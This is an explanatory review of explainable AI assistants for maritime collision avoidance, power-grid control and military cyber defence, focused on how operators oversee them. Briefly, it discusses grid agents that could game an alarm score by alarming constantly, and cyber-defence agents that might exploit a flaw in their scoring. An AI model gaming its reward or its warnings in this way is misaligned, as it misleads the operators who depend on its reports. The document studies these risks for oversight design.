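Three of the four officers in the study declined the manoeuvre in this trial. They wanted to contact the other vessels and take an alternative that broke a collision rule. The fourth officer accepted the manoeuvre, and must be the participant who said that the comparison had helped in making that decision.

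I don't think the three refusals show that the explanation was unclear. The system compares its proposal only with other candidates on the planner's list, which doesn't include a radio call. An officer can understand that a turn to port would break a rule and still expect to arrange it safely with the other crews by radio. The rules leave some room for this. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues note in *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System* that the rules are deliberately worded broadly to allow for human judgement.

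### What the four officers thought

All four participants held, or had held, management-level certificates as deck officers. After a briefing, each watched videos of four encounters and wrote down whether to accept or decline the proposed manoeuvre. The encounters were a head-on and a crossing situation with one other vessel, and the same two situations with two other vessels. Participants could pause and rewind, although the researchers reminded them that such situations are urgent. A session took 30 to 45 minutes.

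All the officers accepted the manoeuvre in the first two trials, one accepted it in the third, and three did in the fourth. The officers then answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral.

| Question | Response |
|---|---|
| How useful are the explanations for supervising the system? | Favourable |
| How useful are they for understanding its reasoning? | Favourable |
| How useful is an alternative in addition to the original route? | Favourable |
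| Is the information sufficient for the decision? | Uncertain |
| How do the explanations affect the ability to react quickly? | Signs of extra workload |
| What is your overall preference towards them? | Favourable |

Comments help explain the less favourable answers. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first trial because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The display lacked a camera feed and the plotting tools that navigators normally use. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one considered slower speeds a poor comparison because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other.

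Winikoff found a similar problem with a pancake-making robot. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, and participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suspects that tossing the pancake had never occurred to them.

Four people can point out such problems, but their ratings are weak evidence of what officers in general think. If only half of all officers liked these explanations, four chosen at random would all like them one time in 16. The participants also knew they were evaluating something new, and Jose and colleagues warn that the novelty may have raised the scores.

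The study's design had problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. Nobody judged the same encounters without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations changed any decisions. Winikoff's experiment did include such a group, and neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. The ship study also can't show whether a comparison helps an officer reject a bad manoeuvre, because it had no trials with deliberately faulty proposals and its planner was given the exact position of every vessel. The researchers asked about reaction speed instead of timing it, so the effect on workload remains uncertain.

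*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) did measure comprehension time, in a larger experiment where 34 navigators viewed 16 traffic situations with four levels of detail about a collision-avoidance system. More detail improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload, but the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. The longer comprehension time supports Jose and colleagues' suggestion to show explanations only on request, at least when there is little time to act. The four officers in their study had mixed views on when explanations should appear.

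### Easy to understand, but rarely a reason to change course

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group about a simpler kind of explanation. Of the 166 people who opened their online survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who reported their experience had spent more than six years at sea.

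Participants saw images of two scenarios, a clear encounter and a crowded one with four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. They first described what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw the images again with output from a "maritime assistant", which recommended an action and scored the importance of speed and rudder in its decision. The researchers had prepared this output in advance, without a working AI, and it was always correct.

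Participants found the output easy to understand, rating it above 4 out of 5 on average. But the median response to the statement "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" was 2, or "somewhat disagree". Agreement was slightly higher in the crowded scenario.

This could be healthy independence. Experienced seafarers had formed a view of the traffic, understood the advice and kept to their own judgement. Their comments show that they value this independence. Some feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves or that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, and others pointed out that faulty sensors or false GPS signals could lead to wrong advice. The fear of passivity has some support. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports a tendency towards passive decision-making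 in simulator tests with nautical students and licensed navigators when displays of a system's reasoning were added.

The explanation may also have had no effect. Importance scores for speed and rudder are easy to read, but they don't identify the vessel that makes a turn necessary, the expected clearance or the rule that applies. An officer who disagreed with the advice would find little in them to change their mind.

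The survey can't distinguish between these readings, because participants' own decisions were generally correct before they saw the assistant, so they had no good reason to change them, however useful the explanation was. To tell the readings apart, researchers would need cases in which the participant is wrong and the assistant is right, and others in which the assistant is wrong. Controlled experiments on advice can provide both. Researchers would also need to ask about confidence, because an explanation that confirms an officer's decision leaves the officer's answer unchanged but might still make a second call to the captain unnecessary. One participant expected the assistant to give young officers more confidence.

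### Turning a copy of the controller into sentences

The reasons given for the ship planner's choice come from the same penalties that determine it. With other vehicles, the people building the explanations may lack access to the control software, or it may change too often for them to keep up. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) proposed imitating the software with a decision tree, a series of simple questions that ends in a prediction.

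They had underwater vehicles in mind, which communicate slowly and unreliably. Such a vehicle might interrupt its journey to surface for a GPS fix, and an operator who doesn't know why may abort the mission. The method has four steps:

1. A program records the vehicle's state and its current behaviour during simulated missions.
2. A learning algorithm builds a tree that predicts the behaviour from the state.
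3. During a real mission, the program follows the branch that matches the latest state and stores the behaviour, its cause and the time, for example (obstacle avoidance, obstacle found, time).
4. A text generator turns this into a sentence, such as that the vehicle has changed its path to avoid an obstacle.

In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis and colleagues tested the approach with surface vehicles. They trained a decision tree with at most 15 end points on 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. The tree used five facts, including the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle, to predict one of six behaviours. It was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% in a trial on the Charles River in Boston. The trial was easier in one respect, because the vehicle never had to hold its position, one of the behaviours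 the tree had confused with others.

The remaining errors can produce false explanations. In one simulated mission, a vehicle had already begun to survey an area, but the recorded progress indicator still had its value for travelling. The tree therefore predicted travel, and the operator would have read that the vehicle was still on its way there. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the vehicle's software used some internal state that their program didn't record. Their other results support this, since a neural network, which can represent much more complicated rules than a small tree, was no more accurate on the same five facts.

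A copy can also predict the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose a vehicle surfaces whenever its position becomes uncertain, which in training happened to be every 20 minutes. A tree that predicted surfacing from elapsed time would be right on every such mission, but its explanation would be false. The accuracy figures can't show this error because they measure only whether the predicted behaviour matches the vehicle's. The error matters more for "What if?" questions, which may concern situations that never occurred in training. Rerunning the vehicle's own software, as in the driving simulations, would avoid the problem but requires access to that software.

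Even the reasons extracted from the copy depend on the extraction method. When the vehicle was surveying, the tree identified this from the progress indicator alone. Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, also credited the current objective and whether it had changed. The system bases its written explanations on Shapley values, so an operator may read about a cause that the tree never tested.

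A system that explains its own rules doesn't rely on a copy of them, but its explanations can still be wrong. El-Mihoub and colleagues' ship assistant applies the COLREGs as logical rules and lists the facts behind each recommendation. It correctly classified all 101 pairs of ships in a standard set of encounters when the data were complete and consistent. However, one of the paper's sample explanations has the correct instruction to give way but puts the other vessel on the ship's port side. Under Rule 15, a ship gives way to a vessel crossing from starboard. The accompanying list of facts gives the correct positions, so the mistake is probably in the sentence template.

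## A power-grid assistant that raises alarms and suggests actions

The ship's planner always proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty, even when every candidate is bad. Power-grid researchers have tried to build agents that warn the operator when the agent has no good action left, early enough for the operator to take over. Later assistants list several possible actions, show what each would do to the grid and let the operator choose.

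### What to do about an overloaded line

A power line heats up as it carries more current. If it stays above its limit for too long, protective equipment disconnects it and its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. A chain of such failures can cause a large blackout. In Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid company RTE, an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes.

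Power spreads over all the available paths in a grid, with more of it flowing where there is less resistance, so an operator can't send it down a chosen line. Instead, the operator changes the paths. Lines meet at substations, where they connect to metal bars called busbars. Opening a switch between two busbars splits the substation in two and forces some of the power to take another route. Switching costs little, but even a small grid offers tens of thousands of possible actions. The main alternative is redispatching, in which the grid company pays power producers to change their output. This is expensive, and it takes longer because operators have to contact the producers. Operators also try to keep the grid N−1 secure, meaning it can survive the loss of any one component.

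Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes how a control room operator at TenneT, the Dutch grid company, responded when the load on one connection rose to 110%. He began to prepare a backup plan and checked the forecast, which showed no such problem. At 120%, alarms confirmed that he had to act. He worked out two ways to reroute the power and simulated both, but neither was good enough. Koster notes that the forecasts don't indicate why a problem occurs, so operators have to work out what changed by comparing forecasts with live measurements, the weather and maintenance schedules, while the grid remains at risk.

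Sometimes the best response to a forecast problem is to wait. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the forecasts at 7:00 show two possible incidents. One, at about 9:00, has three possible remedies. The other, at about 8:30 in a different area, has only one, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it. By 8:00, the first problem has disappeared from the forecast, so acting on it at 7:00 would have been a waste. The paper proposes an assistant that shows the time left to act on each problem, the problem's background, and the expected effect of each available action.

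### Alarms on a limited budget

In 2021, RTE and its partners held a competition for agents that run a simulated grid by themselves. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its design and results. The grid was about a third of a standard test network with 118 nodes. Every five minutes, an agent could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and could also adjust power plants. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. An agent failed as soon as any customers lost power.

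The agents also had to raise an alarm when they had little confidence in their own actions, and name which of three areas was in danger. An agent could otherwise play safe by raising alarms constantly, so each alarm used up part of a budget that represented the operator's attention. If α_t is the budget at step t, then

- α_(t+1) = α_t − 1 if the agent raises an alarm;
- α_(t+1) = α_t + 1.5/288 if it doesn't, up to a maximum of 3.

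A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day. An agent needs a budget of at least 1 to raise an alarm. With a full budget it can raise three in a row, but once the budget is empty it has to wait 16 hours before it can raise another.

The organisers considered 35 minutes the ideal warning time, long enough for an operator to study the problem. An alarm counted as relevant if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. If d is the warning time in minutes, a relevant alarm scores

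100 × (1 − |35 − d| / 25) × F,

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. If there were several relevant alarms, the best one counted. An agent scored 100 if it got through the whole week without a failure, and −200 if it failed without a relevant alarm.

Suppose an agent starts the day with a full budget and a blackout occurs at 18:00.

| Time | Event | Budget afterwards |
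|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | First alarm | 2.00 |
| 10:00 | Second alarm | 1.13 |
| 12:00 | Third alarm | 0.25 |
| 17:20 | The agent finds no remedy for an overload but can't raise an alarm | 0.58 |
| 18:00 | Blackout | 0.63 |

The agent scores −200, because its last alarm came six hours before the failure. Without the alarm at noon, it would have had a budget of 1.58 at 17:20. It could then have given 40 minutes' warning and scored 100 × (1 − 5/25) = 80 for naming the right area, or about 54 for the wrong one. (The paper's own results don't quite follow its formula. They fit a version that squares the fraction, which would give 96 and 64.)

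The budget makes an agent choose between warning now and keeping the ability to warn later. But no operator took part in the competition, and the organisers chose its numbers without measuring anyone's attention. A single number also can't represent everything that overloads people at work. Overload is a practical concern for remote robotaxi staff too.

### How well the agents warned

The competition attracted 100 participants. The winning agent, Xd_silly, had an average alarm score of 52, compared with 31 for the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, and −5.5 for the agent in fifth place. The top two agents each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks. Xd_silly raised a relevant alarm before five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina did so before four of its eight.

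They were much worse at locating the problem. Judging by the individual scores, only one of those nine alarms earned full marks for the area, while guessing among the three areas at random would have earned full marks about three times.

The alarm score barely reflects false alarms, because an agent that gets through the week scores 100 however many alarms it has raised. Xd_silly raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it kept the grid running, and it failed only eight times. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, since the agent could have solved a problem despite having low confidence that it would, but an operator would still have had to look into each one.

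One agent, Xd_silly, simulated sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none was likely to relieve an overload. The other, SupremaciaChina, reacted more directly to overloads, although it also used a model trained to identify when an alarm was appropriate. SupremaciaChina had too little budget for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Xd_silly. In one test week, SupremaciaChina used its last alarm more than an hour before a blackout and couldn't raise another.

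Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raises an alarm if one line is disconnected and another is overloaded. They combined it with an agent that never acts and one that uses simulations to look for remedies. Neither agent got through any of the 24 test scenarios, so each had 24 failures to warn about.

| Alarm rule | Successful alarms, agent that never acts | Successful alarms, agent that looks for remedies |
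|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 14 | 10 |
| Simple rule plus simulated loss of further lines | 21 | 13 |

An overload that nobody responds to is a fairly reliable sign of failure. But a capable agent can fix many overloads, so the rule used up the budget on problems that the agent then solved. A warning system for a capable agent therefore has to predict which problems the agent can't handle, which is harder than detecting a problem on the grid.

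### Ranked actions with simulated effects

An alarm tells the operator to take over but not what to do. The company enliteAI, whose agent won the 2022 competition, turned that agent into an assistant that suggests actions. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, describe five steps:

1. A program watches the grid for lost lines and for lines that are about to exceed their limits.
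2. When it finds a problem, the agent searches for actions, or sequences of actions, that would solve it. A policy trained by trial and error in a simulator guides the search.
3. The assistant shows the operator a ranked list of the best candidates, taking N−1 security into account.
4. The operator tests candidates in a simulation that calculates the resulting load on each line.
5. The operator confirms one candidate, the system applies it to the grid, and the monitoring continues.

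The assistant produces its suggestions in less than three seconds, but Fuxjäger and colleagues didn't measure how long an operator needs to compare them. They report no test with operators, so it is unknown whether people make better decisions with the list than without it, or whether they would notice that the first suggestion was bad. The prototype ran on a simulated grid.

Simulating an action shows the operator its likely effect but not what caused the overload. The operator at TenneT would still have had to find out why the forecast was wrong. A wrong forecast can also make a bad action look good in simulation. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested this by planning switching actions for one forecast and then changing the wind power, for example by raising it 25% in the east and lowering it 25% in the west. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few led to much worse overloads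 than doing nothing. The assistant would be safer if it showed how each candidate action performs under several forecasts, and the researchers were already considering adding this.

The same agent can draw up plans for the next day. The operator can set how strongly it should prefer switching over redispatching, from 0 (redispatching only) to 1 (switching only). The researchers tried five settings on 246 simulated days with congestion. The table shows congestion relative to doing nothing, switching relative to the switching-only plan, and redispatching relative to the redispatching-only plan.

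| Preference for switching | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The middle settings left less congestion than either extreme. The choice among them depends on priorities, because more switching wears out equipment and takes the grid further from its usual layout, while more redispatching costs more. The assistant shows several plans side by side and leaves the choice to the operator.

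### A tool in use at TenneT

TenneT's operators already use a tool that works this way, although they use it to plan ahead, not to respond to emergencies. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe its first version, which covers nine substations. For each plan, a table shows the highest line load at each time of day, with and without the loss of a component, and how much switching the plan needs. Operators can open a plan's details to see which switches to change. The tool thus gives evidence for and against several options, an approach that some researchers prefer to recommending one. Fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

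The software can select 20 to 30 plans for each day, but the first version uses a fixed shortlist, which TenneT updates about once a month, because computing new plans takes too long. Operators also have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, and a new set every day could overload them. Like the alarm budget, the shortlist limits the demands on operators, but it sometimes leaves out the best plan for that day.

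*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator completed 11 small tasks with the tool in the control room, and four operators made no mistakes and needed no help. Three operators then worked through larger tasks. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Operators | Score |
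|---|---|---|
| Success in the small tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |

Including every user is a strength, and the test shows that operators can use the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool improves their decisions. The researchers had picked two of the three operators in the second part because they had done very well in the first. A workload of zero suggests the tasks were much easier than a difficult shift. The tool never gave poor advice during the test, so the results don't show whether operators would notice if it did.

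*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls GridOptions the first decision-support tool of its kind in real control rooms. Others now exist. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, counts 13 grid companies that partly use software to find better switching plans. Usually, a support team runs the software and advises the control room. NESO found no company that had fully integrated such a tool with its other systems, and it considers the tools' user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms. A newer TenneT project, described in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on better algorithms for finding the plans.

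### Recommendation, joint decisions and full automation

The competition agents ran the grid themselves, while GridOptions only offers plans. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sorts such systems into three modes, intended for railways and air traffic as well as power grids.

| Mode | What the AI system does | What the operator does |
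|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted human control | Gathers information and may suggest options | Carries out every action |
| Joint decision-making | Observes, decides and acts alongside the operator | Does the same, and both keep track of what the other is doing |
| Full AI-based control | Carries out whole tasks by itself | Assigns the tasks and takes over if something goes wrong |

GridOptions belongs to the first mode, in which the operator needs to compare options before acting. Under full automation, the operator needs early warning of problems and enough awareness of the grid to take over. That awareness is hard to maintain for someone who rarely intervenes. In the joint mode, the system also has to learn what the operator wants and what the operator has already done.

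Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that no single mode suits every situation, and that TenneT should try the more advanced ones only after GridOptions has proved reliable. They use the framework to identify features the tool lacks, such as showing how uncertain its results are and letting operators enter their own plans to compare with the others. The paper doesn't compare how well people perform in the three modes, so it provides no evidence that joint decision-making works better than recommendation.

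In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) describe how the joint mode could work at TenneT. After a sudden failure, the operator would restrict the search to one region and set a five-minute limit, and the system would return a few options. With several hours to spare, the operator could fix the layout of one substation and ask for the best plan for another. A day ahead, when weather forecasts still differ, the operator would look for a plan that works under more than one forecast. Operators have not yet tested these designs for a future interface.

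There is even less evidence from railway and air-traffic staff. AI4REALNET, an EU research project, develops assistants for all three industries. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report up to September 2025, states that the project had settled on 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and ways to assess users' workload and trust, but it gives no results from trials with staff. In February 2026, Bessa's *AINETUS* presented the project's open-source software for power grids, which combines suggested actions with alarms that predict when an agent will fail. The project planned to integrate the parts at RTE in April 2026.

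### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, or in managing road traffic. An agent that switches lines to prevent blackouts would probably qualify as high-risk. A tool that only offers plans for the next day might not, because Article 6 exempts some systems that do preparatory work and pose no significant risk. Railways and aviation come under separate EU safety laws.

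Article 13 concerns information. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions that cover, among other things:

- the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could create risks;
- where applicable, any functions that help to explain its output;
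- the measures for human oversight.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

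The Act doesn't require alarms, ranked lists or any other particular type of explanation. But a button for rejecting suggestions is of little use if operators can't tell which suggestions to reject.

These duties concern the people who run the grid, not the households it serves. Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation, but it excludes critical infrastructure.

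The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

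## Cyber-defence agents and the analysts who follow them

Grid operators often have several minutes to compare switching plans, but an attack on a computer network can spread much faster, and many military vehicles and ships carry nobody trained to stop it. The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) ran from 2021 to March 2025 and developed agents that could respond on their own. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a government agency, funded it. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the consultancy Frazer-Nash was responsible for the agents and QinetiQ for testing them. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports more than 100 research tasks and over £20 million of funding for the work on agents.

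Most of the agents learn through reinforcement learning, by trial and error in a simulated network that scores their actions. Security analysts, who sort alerts and respond to attacks, follow what the agents do. If an agent cuts off a server, an analyst needs to know why, what the attacker has changed and what remains to be repaired. The attacker and the agent both alter the network, so if a machine goes offline, either could have caused it.

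### Five parts of an explanation

One ARCD team, from the companies BMT and Mind Foundry, divided explanations into what, when, where, why and how. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) summarises the results. The table applies these categories to an invented incident.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What happened, and what did the agent do? | An intruder took control of a server, and the agent removed the intruder |
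| When? | The intrusion came at step 12 and the response at step 14 |
| Where? | On server 2, which links the office computers to the control network |
| Why did the agent respond? | The intruder had administrator access and could soon have done serious damage |
| How did it respond? | It returned the server to an earlier, clean state |

The team built a dashboard with two views. The step-by-step view shows an incident one action at a time, while the postmortem view covers a whole run and can show, for example, every repair the agent made to one machine. Revell notes that the two need different designs. During an attack, an analyst mainly needs the latest step. Afterwards, it may matter more that the agent repaired the same machine six times, which suggests the repairs didn't work.

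### Three ways to answer "why"

To explain why the agent acted, the team used scenario replay, Shapley values and reward decomposition. A replay shows the recorded incident in order. An analyst can see, for example, that the agent restored the server two steps after an alert, but unlike AXIS's reruns, a plain replay can't show whether the alert caused the agent to restore it.

Shapley values, which Gavriilidis and colleagues also used for their vehicles, average an input's effect over every order in which the agent could receive its inputs. In an invented example, an agent scores each possible action, and two inputs affect its score for restoring a server: whether an attacker has scanned the server and whether the attacker has access to it.

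| Information the agent has | Score for restoring the server |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Scan only | 0.2 |
| Access only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Access adds 0.4 if the agent learns of it first and 0.7 if it already knows about the scan. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The scan adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. Together they account for the full rise of 0.8. With n inputs, the value of input i is

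φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs through every set of the other inputs and v(S) is the score when the agent has only the information in S. The first bracket gives every order of arrival the same weight.

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied this to agents defending a simulated factory network. The network has 13 machines, and the basic agent receives four bits about each, or 52 in total. An exact calculation would involve more than four quadrillion sets of inputs, so software estimates the values.

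For every agent they tested, information about the attacker's access had the highest Shapley values, followed by information about scans. The researchers also withheld each kind of information to see how much worse the agents performed. One agent's average score, where 0 is perfect, fell from about −18 to −45 without scan information and to −781 without access information. The two methods didn't entirely agree, because losing scan information did especially severe damage to another agent's performance even though access information had the higher Shapley values.

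Foley and colleagues wanted to check that the agents were defending the network and not exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They conclude that the agents are aware of the need to remove attackers, but the results support only the weaker claim that the agents rely on knowing where the attackers are. An agent that exploited a scoring flaw might need the same information.

Reward decomposition shows what the agent expects to gain. Agents in this network lose 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary computer on which the attacker has administrator access, 1 for each such server, and 10 when the attacker disrupts the server that runs the factory. They also lose 1 point whenever they restore a machine, because restoring interrupts its work. Instead of learning only the expected total Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, an agent can learn a separate estimate for each kind of penalty, so that

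Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c stands for one kind of penalty.

Suppose an attacker controls one ordinary computer and one server. The table uses the network's real penalties with invented forecasts for the next ten turns.

| Source of the penalty | Restore the server | Stop the malicious program | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer under attacker's control | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Server under attacker's control | 0 | −4 | −10 |
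| Disruption of the factory | −1 | −2 | −6 |
| Restoring a machine | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −3 | −7 | −17 |

The agent restores the server. Compared with stopping the program, this saves 4 points by ending the attacker's control sooner and 1 by making disruption less likely, but loses 1 for the restoration itself. An analyst who sees all three differences learns the drawback of the agent's choice as well as its benefits. The ship planner's written reasons leave out the drawbacks of its choices.

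The decomposition is faithful if the agent chooses its action by adding up these estimates. If researchers train the separate estimates afterwards, to explain an agent that learned only the total, the estimates could be wrong about the agent's reasons, just as a decision-tree copy of a vehicle's controller could be. The explanation also covers only what the engineers included in the score. Here every restoration subtracts 1 point, even if a ship is using that server to navigate.

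### Context and remedial actions

Revell reports that informal feedback and user evaluations suggested analysts also needed visual explanations of "Context and Remedial Actions" to support the technical ones. The poster doesn't give the number of participants or define the phrase, but the technical explanations lack information about what changed and what to do now. An analyst may know that the agent restored a server because of the attacker's access, and still not know who depends on that server, which other machines the attacker reached or whether anyone needs to change a password.

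Part of the context is where the attacker is heading. A team at BAE Systems trained a neural network to watch a simulated attacker and predict its target. In preliminary results, the model predicted the targeted user better than the exact machine. Its predictions were usually in the right branch of the computer network, but identifying the machine became harder as the computer network grew. Knowing the right branch may be enough for an analyst to decide where to look first.

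VIRA (Virtual Incident Response Analyst) addresses remedial actions more directly. The company Exalens designed it for equipment in the field whose operator isn't a security expert. It analyses alerts, then either contains the attack itself or recommends a containment step the operator can understand. Containment is meant to gain time until a specialist can make a full repair. VIRA trains in a simulation that translates different kinds of alerts into one fixed set of categories, which makes VIRA easier to move to another network.

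Exalens tried VIRA on a physical network of sensors, servers, laptops and a small mobile robot, and subjected it to a real attack. The published examples cover three stages.

| Attack stage | VIRA's action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sets up remote control of a machine | Dismissed an alert, then blocked one type of connection to the attack's destination | Suitable, because the block was precise |
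| The machine scans the network | Applied an extended block to one type of connection | Suitable, because the machine had already behaved maliciously |
| The attacker tries many passwords | Dismissed an alert, then blocked one type of connection to the attack's destination | Suitable, because the block was precise |

Precise blocks are a sensible immediate measure, because cutting off a whole machine could stop the robot from working. The second judgement depends on context, because administrators scan their own networks too. An operator who saw only the scan couldn't tell whether the block was justified. The first and third responses would also need explaining to a non-expert, who might wonder why VIRA dismissed an alert and then acted as if there were an attack.

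The researchers considered the actions comparable to those of a human defender. But three examples from one attack are too few to show how often VIRA would block something harmless, and the published results include no test of whether non-experts understood its recommendations. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2023) credits Exalens with the programme's first complete autonomous defence of a real system against a real attack. By early 2025, Exalens and Frazer-Nash had installed their first-aid agent on a Dstl drone system, and Frazer-Nash reports that it integrated successfully in initial field trials. Another company, Tulpa, had interviewed more than ten military stakeholders about what users would need from such agents.

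### What didn't work

The company Decision Lab built an interpretable model so that users wouldn't need separate explanations. The model combined a neural network with logical rules to identify employees who misuse their access, and users could query individual rules. The interface worked well, but the model was poor at recognising malicious employees, partly because their behaviour overlapped with that of innocent ones. Frazer-Nash adds that a more accurate model would need more complex processing, which would probably make it harder to explain.

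Cambridge Consultants instead looked inside an agent's neural network. The team recorded which artificial neurons became active, identified those that mattered for each action, and used them to work out how the computer network appeared to the agent. The neural network's later layers discarded some of the agent's observations. Discarding irrelevant details is normal, but Revell leaves open whether the agent keeps everything it needs. Explanations based on those layers also lack the discarded observations. If the layers contain no sign of an intruder on a machine, the agent may still have received an alert and discarded it, so an analyst should also check the original alerts.

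Revell also warns against confusing the quality of an explanation with the quality of the agent. People may dislike a clear, accurate explanation because it reveals a foolish action, or like a vague one because the action was obviously right. Decision Lab had a version of this problem because its model's poor results made it hard to show that the explanations helped. Researchers could separate judgments of the explanation from judgments of the agent by showing people several explanations of the same action.

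Explanations can also create a security risk, because an outsider might use them to reconstruct a model's private training data. In provisional results from Intellium AI, the company's best combination of protections increased the error in the reconstructed data by an average of 33%.

### A score that decides when to call an analyst

An ARCD project by the company Advai explored an agent that would express low confidence in unfamiliar situations. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system, C-MADF, that combines several such signals into a score and uses it to decide whether to act alone or ask a human.

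C-MADF first learns from past records which events in the network cause which. It uses the result to restrict the order of its own steps, so that it can't jump from a first alert to a countermeasure without collecting evidence. Two policies then assess the permitted actions. One aims to stop threats, and the other opposes disruptive actions that lack good evidence. The system measures how much they disagree and calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS):

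ETS = w₁ × Clarity + w₂ × Completeness + w₃ × Confidence.

The weights add up to 1, and each part lies between 0 and 1.

- **Clarity** is high when a few inputs dominate the decision, a simple formula approximates the policy well nearby, and small changes to the inputs don't reorder the actions.
- **Completeness** is high when the system has seen many similar situations, its actions in nearby situations are varied, and many inputs contribute to the decision.
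- **Confidence** is high when the best action is well ahead of the others, the estimates of its value are consistent, and the two policies agree.

The system escalates if the ETS is below one threshold or the disagreement is above another. In the paper's example, a score of 0.82 is high enough to proceed. Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 with parts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.85 would produce it: 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.34 = 0.82. (These weights and parts are invented.)

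A weighted sum lets a high score on one part offset a low score on another. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the system has hardly ever seen a similar situation, so completeness is only 0.2. If clarity and confidence are both 1, the score is 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.76, and the system acts alone even though a human should probably review such an unfamiliar case. The parts also conflict, because relying on more inputs raises completeness but lowers clarity.

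Despite its name, the score doesn't measure whether anyone understands the explanation, and an analyst could be baffled by a decision that scores 0.95. All the score's components come from the system itself, and their weights are set by comparing the score with whether the recommended action was correct, consistent with the causal model and stable. Zhang and colleagues say the score represents the system's internal reliability, and they leave tests of analysts' decision times, overrides and workload for later.

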